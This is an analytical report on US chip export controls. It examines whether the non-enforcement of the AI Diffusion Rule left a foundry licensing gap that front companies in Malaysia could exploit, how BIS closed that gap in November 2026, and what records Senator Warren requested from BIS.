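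These reports cover only authorized designers, so a foundry need not report an order from a company that is neither approved nor authorized. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not need a report on such a company if the foundry had to apply for a license before supplying it, because the application would contain much the same information. If no license is required, BIS may receive neither a report nor an application. Warren's demand covers the quarterly reports, but the orders that worry her most might not appear in them.

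### Why the presumption needs a license requirement

The foundry rule mainly governs how a manufacturer classifies a chip, and classification alone does not determine whether a sale needs a license. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must comply with "all license requirements applicable to items specified in 3A090.a". If no such requirement applies to the destination or the buyer, the foundry can ship a chip presumed to be a powerful AI processor without seeking a license from BIS.

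Before 2025, the license requirements for these chips covered only part of the world. In 2023 BIS extended the requirement for China to three groups of countries, D:1, D:4 and D:5. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes another requirement in the same rule, which applies worldwide but depends on the buyer. Sending a controlled chip to a company requires a license if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company is located. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's openly owned subsidiary in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian company with no apparent Chinese parent, because Malaysia is in none of the three country groups.

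The AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to every country, with exceptions for sales that BIS considered low-risk. One exception covered buyers from a short list of close allies. Another covered private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries that needed the chips for development, production or storage. The foundry rule narrowed both exceptions so that they applied to 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorized designer had designed them. An unvetted designer would therefore face the presumption, the worldwide license requirement and the loss of both exceptions.

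Warren reads the foundry rule as requiring no licenses by itself, but it can also be read as requiring them. In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule "imposes a broader license requirement" on foundries and packaging companies for shipments anywhere in the world. The law firm ArentFox Schiff used the same words in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*. BIS expected the rule to produce 375 additional license applications a year but gave no breakdown by country. Some of these could have been for sales to China that already needed a license.

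The regulatory text mostly supports Warren. BIS cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) of the EAR for the worldwide requirement, and said in the same document that the AI Diffusion Rule had imposed the requirement there. The foundry rule amended a different part of § 742.6. It also reprinted the license requirements for entry 3A090, including a line about destinations worldwide, but that line refers back to the AI Diffusion Rule's provision. As first printed, the line applied the worldwide control to the whole entry "except 3A090.a", the opposite of what BIS had described. BIS corrected the entry's license requirement in February 2025.

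A foundry might need a license for more chips under the foundry rule and for more countries under the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could reasonably describe the combined result as a broader license requirement for foundries, but that requirement might not survive if BIS ignored the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What Commerce announced on May 13, 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave exporters 120 days from publication to comply with most of it, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*. The Federal Register published the rule on January 15, so companies would have had to comply with the worldwide license requirement starting May 15. Commerce made its announcement two days earlier, on May 13.

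In BIS's press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department announced "a rescission" of the diffusion rule and said BIS planned to publish a regulation to formalize it. Kessler had meanwhile told enforcement officials not to enforce the diffusion rule. Commerce objected that the rule would burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It promised a replacement but gave no date. The press release does not mention the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

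A press release cannot amend a federal regulation. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the text of the EAR was unchanged, and the law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) described the rule as paused. The license requirement for Malaysia therefore remained in the regulations, but the agency responsible for enforcing it had publicly promised not to.

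Baker McKenzie advised that, for practical purposes, the announcement "appears to restore" the rules that existed before the AI Diffusion Rule. On that reading, the license requirements still applied to the three country groups and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS confirmed the headquarters requirement in May 2026 (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). Baker McKenzie presented its reading only as "likely" and did not address foundries.

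Commerce also issued three guidance documents on the day of the announcement, which it presented as strengthening controls. In one, it listed signs that a buyer might be diverting chips and recommended that sellers check when a customer was incorporated and who owns it. In another, it said that advanced AI chips designed or made by Chinese companies had probably been produced in violation of US rules, and that it presumed this of specific Huawei Ascend models. This seems to be the closest the government has come to an official position on the chips in the TSMC case, but it is a warning to potential buyers and users and does not assign blame to any manufacturer.

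Few people in Congress wanted the AI Diffusion Rule back in full. On July 31, 2025, Warren and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote that it had been "rightfully criticized for being overly complicated and burdensome", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule*. They asked the administration to preserve two things in the replacement, neither of them about foundries: incentives to keep most AI computing infrastructure in the United States, and security requirements for data centers abroad.

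BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a rule published mainly to address remote access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had been in the regulations for 22 months, but companies had never had to comply with its worldwide license requirement.

### One order under both rules

Suppose a company formed a few weeks ago in Malaysia asks a foundry in Taiwan to make an AI processor. The company says it designed the chip and that its owners are Malaysian. The finished product will have 45 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and the foundry will package it in Taiwan and ship it to Malaysia. Suppose also that the chip is subject to the EAR and that the order is too large for the AI Diffusion Rule's separate exception for small amounts of computing power.

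The foundry cannot overcome the presumption. The company is not on the approved list, and it cannot be an authorized designer because Malaysia is not an eligible country. The chip has 45 billion transistors, well over the limit of 30 billion. The foundry must therefore treat it as a 3A090.a chip, whatever the company says about its performance. This is true in all three periods below.

| When the foundry ships | Status of the worldwide license requirement | Does the foundry need a license? |
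|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | In the regulations, but companies had until May 15 to comply | Probably not |
| After May 15, 2025, if BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule | In force | Yes |
| After May 13, 2025, under the non-enforcement decision | In the regulations, but BIS had said it would not enforce it | Not in practice, if the decision also covers foundries |

In February 2025 the presumption already applied, because foundries had to comply with the new rule from January 31, but no one yet had to comply with the license requirement for Malaysia. This is not certain, since BIS had described the foundry rule as imposing a worldwide requirement of its own, and a cautious foundry might have waited or asked for advice. But BIS limited the January 31 date to text that the foundry rule revised, and the provision on worldwide licenses came from the other rule. The Biden administration's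 own timetable therefore probably included the gap that Warren attributes to the Trump administration, though it would have closed the gap automatically after three and a half months, on May 15.

If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule from that date, the foundry would have had to apply for a license and name the buyer. The exception for private companies would not have helped, because the designer was neither approved nor authorized. BIS could have asked who was behind a company with no history that wanted a large number of AI processors, and refused the license. Officials can be deceived too, especially by a front company with convincing documents. But before any chips left the factory, they could have checked the buyer against intelligence and other records that a foundry does not have.

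Under the non-enforcement decision, the foundry still presumes that it is making a controlled AI chip, but it can ship to Malaysia without applying for a license if it believes what the company says about who owns it. It also does not have to file a quarterly report, because the company is not an authorized designer. If the real parent company is in China, the 2023 rule required a license for the sale, and the foundry has violated that rule. The foundry gap, if it exists, deprives BIS of advance notice of the order, although supplying a Chinese front company remains illegal.

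Small changes to the example change the answer. If the company's records showed a parent in Shenzhen, the foundry would need a license in all three periods. If the designer were from Taiwan and agreed to the reporting terms, the foundry could accept the designer's statement that the chip was below the performance limits, and BIS would learn of the sale from a quarterly report. The presumption would also not apply to a 25-billion-transistor chip from the original Malaysian company, even with the AI Diffusion Rule fully in force, as long as the foundry or an approved company packaged the chip and attested to the transistor count. The original order has needed a license again since November 2026 because BIS added Malaysia by name to the countries covered, as Morrison Foerster reports.

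This gap would not have covered the order that led to the rule, because the buyer, Sophgo, was in China, where the license requirement for 3A090.a chips dates from 2022 and never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. If Sophgo placed the same order under the non-enforcement decision, the foundry would have to presume that the chip was controlled and apply for a license, unless the transistor count was low enough. Warren's claim that the decision "brings the United States back to the very circumstances" that allowed Huawei to get its chips therefore goes too far for a buyer openly based in China, whose word about a chip's performance a foundry can no longer accept. It better describes what could happen if Huawei used a company in a country like Malaysia and hid the connection.

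## Whether the gap Warren describes exists

Between May 2025 and November 2026, a foundry could apparently have shipped a powerful AI chip to an unvetted company in Malaysia without applying to BIS first, much as Warren said. BIS documents from May to July 2026 support most of her argument. The administration mainly answered that supplying a Chinese front company remained illegal. That is largely right, but it does not explain how BIS would learn of such a sale before the chips left the factory. No public evidence shows that chips reached China through this gap, and BIS has since closed it for Malaysia and four other countries.

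Warren's argument, in the letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, has five steps:

1. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule does not itself require a license.
2. The license requirement for third countries such as Malaysia came from the AI Diffusion Rule.
3. BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025.
4. BIS later confirmed that it was enforcing the requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and similar places, but did not extend this to other buyers.
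5. A front company that hides its Chinese connection can therefore get advanced chips without any prior review by BIS.

### Where the worldwide requirement came from

The first step is the most open to legal argument, because BIS's introduction to the foundry rule does not quite match its regulatory text. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, took a position between Warren's and BIS's. In his August 6, 2026, letter to Kessler, he wrote of "the worldwide license requirement in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule", but acknowledged that the requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. If the foundry rule did adopt the requirement as its own, foundries had to keep applying for licenses whatever happened to the AI Diffusion Rule, but Warren's reading fits the text better.

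BIS has confirmed the second step. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the May 31 document, the agency explained that it first put the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in § 744.23 of the EAR, which restricts particular uses and users. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved it, for the most powerful chips, into § 742.6 "as part of a new worldwide license requirement". By BIS's account, then, the restriction on Chinese-owned buyers already existed when the rule extended it to everyone else in January 2025.

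### What BIS said it was enforcing

Commerce did not mention the foundry rule when it announced the non-enforcement decision in May 2025, so a lawyer could argue that the decision did not apply to foundries. BIS's later statements weakened that argument.

BIS issued the May 31 guidance after companies asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS said it was, because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce the newer rule's requirements did not cover it. BIS also said its non-enforcement policy continued for buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

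The same reasoning does not help show that the foundry rule still had force in Malaysia, because BIS had no older requirement to apply to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent.

BIS gave the clearest statement on July 14, 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It wrote that § 742.6 still specified a worldwide license requirement, but that the agency was "only enforcing this license requirement" in two situations. The first was a shipment to a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also on one of two lists of favored partners. The second was a shipment to a company anywhere in the world with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Malaysia and Singapore, the two countries Warren names, were outside those groups. BIS made no exception for foundries.

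BIS had a reason to describe the limits of enforcement precisely in this rule, even though the rule was about the United Arab Emirates and BIS may not have been thinking of foundries. The rule took the Emirates out of group D:4, so under the existing policy BIS would have stopped enforcing the license requirement there. BIS had to say that it would keep enforcing it, except for the Emirati government and approved companies.

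Warren does not cite this rule, although BIS published it three days before the date on her letter and it supports her third step better than anything she cites. She complains that Kessler "failed to confirm" at a July 14 hearing that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. His agency stated in the Federal Register that same day that it was not enforcing the requirement.

The rule also shows that her fourth step is slightly incomplete. BIS was enforcing the requirement for whole groups of countries as well as for Chinese-owned companies, though this makes no difference to a front company in Malaysia.

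### The June 17 FAQ and its filename

BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on June 17, contains only one question. The question is whether the May 31 guidance covers only the chips and computers in the main control entries or also related products in the ".z" entries. BIS answered that it covers both, including other products that contain the chips. The answer does not mention foundries, packaging companies or the presumption about advanced chips.

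BIS first uploaded the document with a filename beginning "fdd-faqs", which seemed to refer to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, usually abbreviated FDD. According to Warren, the agency later changed the name to "May-31-FAQ" without explanation. The new name describes the contents better, so the change could have been a routine correction.

It could also mean that BIS planned to publish answers about the foundry rule and then removed them. Warren's letter cites a Politico Pro article from June 23, six days after the FAQ appeared, headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers". The article makes a change of plan more likely, but the filename alone doesn't show what an earlier draft contained or who decided against it. Warren asked for the drafts, which could settle the matter.

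Warren writes that the administration "inadvertently" weakened the foundry rule in May 2025. If officials did prepare tighter guidance and Commerce rejected it, the department had chosen to leave the gap open by June 2026. It might have had respectable reasons, such as concern about burdening legitimate customers or a plan to deal with foundries in a larger rule.

### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

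The May 31 guidance dealt with a related problem, the subsidiary gap, in which sellers may have treated the non-enforcement decision as permission to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad. That gap mainly concerned finished chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and buyers whose Chinese ownership was known. Warren's foundry gap concerns chips made to order for buyers who hide their Chinese ownership.

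The subsidiary gap became a political problem in late May. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", that began circulating in Washington on May 29. Its author claimed that the administration had in effect let Chinese companies buy the most advanced AI chips freely. That claim was exaggerated, because the license requirement for shipments to China itself had never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued its guidance two days later, on Sunday, May 31.

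The agency maintained that there had never been a subsidiary gap, because the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout. But Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that members of the administration spent that week arguing over whether their policy had opened a loophole and whether companies had used it to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. A Reuters report carried in NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) called the gap a "potential loophole" that Commerce had created a year earlier.

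BIS has the better legal argument. The law firm Greenberg Traurig agreed that the non-enforcement policy had not changed any license requirement from before 2025, but the firm also described "industry-wide confusion" about how to apply the policy. The confusion is understandable, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the old requirement into the same paragraph as the new worldwide one. An exporter who looked up the old requirement in 2025 would have found it in a provision that BIS had apparently promised not to enforce.

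BIS also seems to have expected that some companies had bought chips without a license. In the guidance, it told legitimate data-center operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice", and referred companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. So the requirement could have remained in force while sellers ignored or misunderstood it.

The administration cannot dismiss the foundry gap in the same way. BIS could point to a requirement that it said it had always enforced in the case of a Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia, but it had said in writing that it was not enforcing the requirement for a company with no known Chinese parent.

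### Liability after a sale and review before it

Kessler gave the administration's most direct answer in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. According to Warren, he said a chip manufacturer would violate US controls if it supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. The May 31 guidance supports that statement where the front company has a Chinese parent. In it, BIS based the requirement on where the parent is headquartered and did not limit it to cases in which the seller knew this.

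The foundry rule also strengthens the government's position after a sale, even where no license requirement applies in advance. A foundry that supplied a front company could no longer defend itself by saying it had believed the customer about the chip's performance.

Warren's complaint is about timing, since a penalty comes only after BIS discovers a violation. The table compares five possible buyers of a chip that a foundry had to presume was controlled. It describes the position in June 2026, after BIS issued its guidance.

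| Buyer | Did the sale need a license? | Would BIS have learned of it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China | Yes | Yes, from the application |
| A Malaysian subsidiary openly owned by a Chinese company | Yes | Yes, if the foundry followed the guidance |
| A Malaysian company that conceals its Chinese parent | Yes | Only if the foundry discovered the parent |
| A Malaysian-owned company secretly buying for a customer in China | Perhaps only for the onward shipment to China | Probably not |
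| A Malaysian-owned company buying for itself | Not in practice | No |

A foundry might find it hard to tell the last three companies apart, since each would present itself as an ordinary Malaysian business. The company that secretly buys for someone else is the hardest case for Kessler's answer, because it has no Chinese parent and the headquarters test may therefore not apply to the foundry's sale. The violation might then occur when the company sends the chips on to China, and the foundry's liability could depend on what it knew.

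The TSMC case shows how slowly enforcement can work after a sale. Moolenaar dates Sophgo's orders to 2023 and 2024, and TechInsights did not find the link to Huawei until October 2024. More than two years later, no penalty has been announced, and even a very large fine would not recover the chips.

Kessler offered conflicting evidence about BIS's ability to catch violators. In his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), he emphasized that BIS had raised its total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He cited a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and said BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people in a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Penalties of this size could well make a foundry more careful about its customers.

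But Kessler also told the committee that BIS's enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". He asked Congress to increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, enforcement positions from 299 to 669, and officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. If BIS cannot pursue all the leads it has, it would have trouble finding a front company that nobody has reported. Reviewing licenses also takes staff, and Kessler requested 38 more positions for the unit that handles them. But under a license requirement, the foundry has to bring the order to BIS, so the agency does not have to find it.

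Kessler did not discuss the foundry question in his prepared testimony. He addressed front companies when answering questions, and by Warren's account he spoke only about whether such a sale would be legal. His answer is compatible with her fifth step, because a front company could escape prior review even though the sale was illegal.

### Who else saw a gap

Several Republicans were among those who raised the problem before Warren. By April, Representative Michael McCaul had introduced a bill that would require a review of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, according to a summary published that month by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group. The summary came out more than a month before BIS's guidance drew wider attention to the non-enforcement decision.

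Analysts noticed an omission soon after the guidance came out. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a June 2 brief that BIS had not mentioned chip producers' duty to check their customers (FDD, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, made the more specific argument that Warren later adopted. He warned that front companies for Chinese firms could still order custom chips from a foundry such as TSMC, the Taipei Times reported. Warren also cites a post McGuire wrote on June 19, two days after BIS published the FAQ.

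In a June 8 letter to Kessler, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to deal directly with overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies that order custom chips. They argued that the gap would otherwise "substantially undermine" every other US restriction on China's access to advanced computing. Their request was narrower than McGuire's warning in one respect. A subsidiary with a Chinese parent already needed a license under the guidance BIS had just issued, so for those buyers BIS mainly had to tell foundries that the guidance applied to them too. A company that conceals its parent, or has none in China, is harder to stop.

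Representative Young Kim, a California Republican, raised a similar concern with Kessler at the July 14 hearing. The Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026) described it as a potential loophole through which Chinese companies could obtain US-designed AI chips using "overseas foundry subsidiaries". The phrase is ambiguous, but Kessler had heard about foundries from a member of the majority party three days before the date on Warren's letter.

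In a letter written the day before Warren's deadline, Moolenaar shared her concern but not her diagnosis. He approved of the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but was troubled that it had created an "ambiguity" about whether foundries could send unpackaged chips to non-approved designers outside China without the required checks. He wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule since it took effect. He added that many in the industry already seemed to believe that the worldwide requirement still applied to them.

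Moolenaar saw a danger that a foundry might adopt the more permissive reading or later use it as a defense. Warren treated the loophole as already open. Both could be right, because companies sometimes follow a rule that the government has stopped enforcing, particularly when one of them faces a possible billion-dollar fine. But Moolenaar gave no evidence for his statement about compliance, and BIS's July 14 notice contradicts the reading he attributed to the industry.

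He proposed two remedies. BIS could issue guidance like that of May 31, stating that the worldwide requirement remained in effect for exports by foundries. Alternatively, it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies into § 744.23. The second would have been more secure because foundries' obligations would no longer have depended on a rule that the administration had disowned.

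The background section of *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release accompanying the letter, wrongly places the AI Diffusion Rule in 2024 and wrongly says the foundry safeguards were incorporated into it. The committee's own errors lend some support to Moolenaar's complaint that the regulations were hard to follow.

### Whether any chips went through

No one has publicly identified a chip that reached China through the foundry gap. The Politico article Warren quotes says only that an "unknown number" may have done so. Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had uncovered any diversion caused by foundries failing to follow the rule, which suggests he did not know of any. The "millions" of chips in both lawmakers' letters are ones TSMC made for Sophgo before the foundry rule existed.

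The subsidiary gap has a larger number attached to it, but it is weak evidence. Hoodline's *Feds Move to Choke Off Nvidia China Chip Workarounds* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which one unnamed industry source estimated that the loophole may have allowed exports of "hundreds of thousands" of chips. The estimate concerns purchases by subsidiaries of Chinese companies and does not show that any foundry made chips for a front company.

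The server case Kessler mentioned shows that people were willing to organize large diversion schemes through Southeast Asia. But they were moving finished servers, so stricter rules for foundries would not have stopped them.

In November, after the rules had changed, a source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been able to use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, The Straits Times reported. Reuters could not verify how those chips came to be made. According to Reuters, TSMC had been allowed to check the computing power and other features of certain Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside the controls. If the 7-nanometer chips passed such a check, they were below the limits and legal to export, so the designers did not need a front company.

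That detail also bears on Moolenaar's claim that foundries were following the rule, because it suggests that TSMC was still checking the designs of Chinese customers in 2026. But BIS had always enforced the license requirement for China, so TSMC had good reason to be careful with those orders. Its treatment of Chinese customers does not show what it did when a new company in Malaysia ordered a chip above the limits.

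The quarterly reports leave out unvetted designers, so investigators would need the foundries' order records, or letters from BIS telling a manufacturer that it did not need a license.

### What BIS changed in November 2026

BIS does not appear to have issued the clarification that Moolenaar wanted in the summer. It changed the regulations on November 19 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect before the public could comment. Most of the attention went to the rule's restrictions on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but BIS also rewrote the parts of the regulations that Warren had complained about.

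The agency formally removed the worldwide license requirement and wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", which confirms Warren's third step. In place of the worldwide requirement, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places for which these chips need a license, because it considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. US-based companies and their subsidiaries can still receive chips in those countries without a license if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other senior officials.

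The license requirement now depends on where the chip is going, so the foundry has to apply for a license even if it believes everything the buyer says. A front company in Malaysia therefore no longer benefits from concealing its Chinese parent.

BIS also made the presumption harder to overcome. The Korean trade reporter 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a foundry or packaging company can no longer overcome it by attesting to a chip's transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five added countries or in group D:1, D:4 or D:5. Only the route for approved and authorized designers remains. A Malaysian company that wants a modest chip with 25 billion transistors would now need approved status, or its foundry would need a license to ship the chip to Malaysia.

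According to 이, the measure is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and keeping each chip's transistor count just below the limit. This goes beyond what Warren had asked about, since such a chip could have escaped the presumption even if BIS had fully enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The measure also burdens honest businesses. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes, and six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS had approved to make the attestations were Korean.

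Warren's letter may have had little to do with the change. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The release describes the rule as a measure on remote access to chips and does not mention foundries.

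BIS explained in the rule that the foundry changes would give the government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced chip factories elsewhere. This is close to Warren's argument for prior review, although BIS did not say that such oversight had been missing since May 2025. Morrison Foerster was more direct, describing a "lack of clarity" before the foundry changes about which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid.

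The new rule is narrower than the system BIS designed in January 2025. Moolenaar had suggested a separate worldwide requirement for foundries, but BIS's summary of the rule describes only requirements for listed countries, Chinese-owned companies and certain data centers. A front company in an unlisted country would seem to be in much the same position as one in Malaysia was before November. BIS could add that country to a list, but only after noticing the problem.

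In addition to using the list of countries, TSMC has told staff to look more closely at customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, according to The Straits Times. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan, as well as Southeast Asia.

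## The six categories of records she asked for

Warren asked for what BIS told companies about licenses, what companies told BIS, and some of the agency's internal papers. In the letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, she limited the first five requests to the period after the non-enforcement decision of May 13, 2025, but set no start date for the sixth.

The disclosure clause covers "information obtained" under the export laws, so whether it applies to a record depends partly on who wrote the record. The last column of the table is an interpretation of that wording, and Commerce or a court could interpret it differently.

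| Request | Records | Who wrote them | Fit with "information obtained" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letters on whether sellers needed a license to supply AI chips to Chinese-owned companies | BIS | Fairly good for advisory opinions, uncertain for other letters |
| 2 | Letters to foundries and packaging companies on whether they needed a license | BIS | Fairly good for advisory opinions, uncertain for other letters |
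| 3 | License applications and decisions | Companies and BIS | Strong |
| 4 | Letters to any company on whether the foundry rule's license requirements still applied | BIS | Fairly good for advisory opinions, uncertain for other letters |
| 5 | Quarterly reports and customer-vetting forms | Foundries | Strong |
| 6 | Drafts of the June 17 FAQ and assessments of the non-enforcement decision | Mostly BIS | Weak |

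### Two readings of "information obtained"

On a narrow reading, an agency obtains only what somebody outside it provides. *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, a Justice Department legal opinion on the 1979 export act, lends this reading some support. It drew on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which defined collecting information partly as "obtaining or soliciting" facts by asking ten or more people or companies outside the federal government the same questions. The Justice Department counted license application forms and other reporting forms as information collected under the export act. The records in requests 3 and 5 are forms of this kind, so they fit the clause even if Commerce insists on the narrow reading.

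The broad reading also covers what BIS produces while running the licensing system. It relies on the examples in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, such as BIS's replies to advisory-opinion requests. Relying on them is difficult for Warren because Congress gave them as examples of information "submitted or obtained" in the rule on keeping information from the public, but the clause on Congress's own access uses only the word "obtained".

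Commerce has read similar words broadly to withhold records from the public. The 1979 act protected "information obtained for the purpose of consideration of, or concerning, license applications". Two newspaper companies asked for the names of everyone licensed to export to Cuba from 1996 to 1999 and the goods and services each license covered. Commerce refused, and the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the act protected the information. In *Durnan v. United States Department*, Commerce argued that the same provision covered every document it was withholding.

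It would be awkward for the department to argue now that a license is not "information obtained" because BIS wrote it. But the Cuba case does not settle whether BIS's letters are "information obtained", since the names and goods on a license come from the company's own application.

### Request 1: letters about Chinese-owned buyers

Warren first asked for any written communication telling a company whether it needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Hong Kong, Macau or a D:5 country such as China. This category includes "is-informed" letters and advisory opinions.

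An is-informed letter notifies a particular company that it needs a license for certain items, buyers or destinations. BIS (2024) describes these requirements as "supplemental", so they can go beyond what the published rules require of everyone else, whereas an advisory opinion only interprets the existing rules. The letter specifies which transactions it covers, how BIS will review applications and how to apply. Ignoring it carries the same civil and criminal penalties as violating any other license requirement.

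BIS was sending is-informed letters during the period Warren chose. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) described a wave of them in late May 2025, about two weeks after the non-enforcement decision. Warren would receive only the letters that dealt with advanced AI chips, but her request includes everything listed in the May 31, 2026 guidance. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, that list includes chips below the 3A090.a limits and other computing products.

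These letters would mainly help test BIS's claim that its license requirement always covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. That claim would be wrong if BIS told a server maker in September 2025 that it could supply a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia without a license. If BIS instead told sellers to apply for a license, their later confusion would look more like their own mistake.

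Request 1 relates only indirectly to the foundry gap, since it concerns buyers whose Chinese ownership is known. The records it seeks could still show how officials interpreted the non-enforcement decision before it became controversial.

### Request 2: letters to foundries and packaging companies

The letters BIS sent to manufacturers are probably the most valuable records on the list for understanding the foundry gap. Warren asked for the same kinds of communication as in request 1, but sent to a foundry or packaging company about chips that the foundry rule presumes are controlled.

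A letter telling TSMC that it could ship such a chip to an unvetted Malaysian designer without a license would come close to proving Warren's case, but it would not show that TSMC shipped anything. The best result for BIS would be a letter, sent soon after May 13, 2025, telling foundries that they still had to apply for licenses worldwide. BIS could then say that the companies that mattered knew the rule, despite its public notice of July 14, 2026.

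An is-informed letter would be harder to interpret. In the foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security stated its power to notify companies that foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and to license requirements. The bureau could have used that power to make TSMC apply for a license for every order from an unvetted Malaysian designer. That would have closed the gap for TSMC without a public announcement, but the letter would not bind other foundries. It might also suggest that officials thought the published rules were not enough, which is Warren's argument.

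Under the same provision, only two senior officials can give or direct such a notice, and they must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. There should therefore be a written record of any binding instruction given by telephone. But Warren asked only for written communications, and an informal assurance that a foundry need not apply might never have been written down.

She also asked for what BIS "provided to" manufacturers, but not for the questions they had sent it. If a foundry wrote to BIS in June 2025 to ask whether it still needed licenses, none of the six requests plainly covers that letter. BIS would have obtained the letter in the ordinary sense of the word, and it would show that the foundry was unsure.

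Another possible omission is the "red flag" letter, in which BIS warns a company that one of its customers may have passed on similar goods illegally. The company must then investigate before filling another order, but the letter itself does not require it to get a license. A warning to TSMC about a Malaysian designer might therefore fall outside request 2. Such a warning would help BIS's case by showing that the agency could find a suspected front company without a license application.

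Advisory opinions fit the disclosure clause better than is-informed letters, which the secrecy rule does not mention. Warren could argue that the letters are "license determinations", which the rule does list, because BIS has determined that a company needs a license. Commerce could answer that the phrase means decisions on license applications.

### Request 3: license applications and decisions

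Warren's third request covers license applications for chips covered by the foundry rule, along with the supporting documents and BIS's decisions. She also asks for the number of applications and any conditions BIS attached to its approvals.

As a rough benchmark, BIS expected the foundry rule to bring in 375 extra applications a year. At that rate, it would have received about 440 between the non-enforcement decision and the date on Warren's letter. If BIS received almost none from foundries for countries like Malaysia and Singapore, Warren's account would be more likely. A steady flow would suggest that foundries believed they still needed licenses. Moolenaar wrote that many in the industry believed this.

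A low number would be weak evidence on its own, though, because foundries may have turned away designers who could not overcome the presumption. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS began pausing new applications in early 2025, which could also have discouraged companies from applying or delayed decisions.

BIS's handling of a single application might reveal more than the total. Suppose a foundry applied to ship a presumed 3A090.a chip to a Malaysian company with no known Chinese parent. If BIS returned the application because no license was necessary, Warren would have written evidence of the gap she alleges. If BIS denied it because the buyer didn't merit a license, or approved it with conditions, the agency was apparently still applying the worldwide requirement to foundries, regardless of what it said in public.

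This request has the best precedent of the six. In early 2026, after Warren and Meeks made a demand about the H200, Commerce gave them information that they said concerned the administration's first license approval. They called the approval alarming but did not publish the details.

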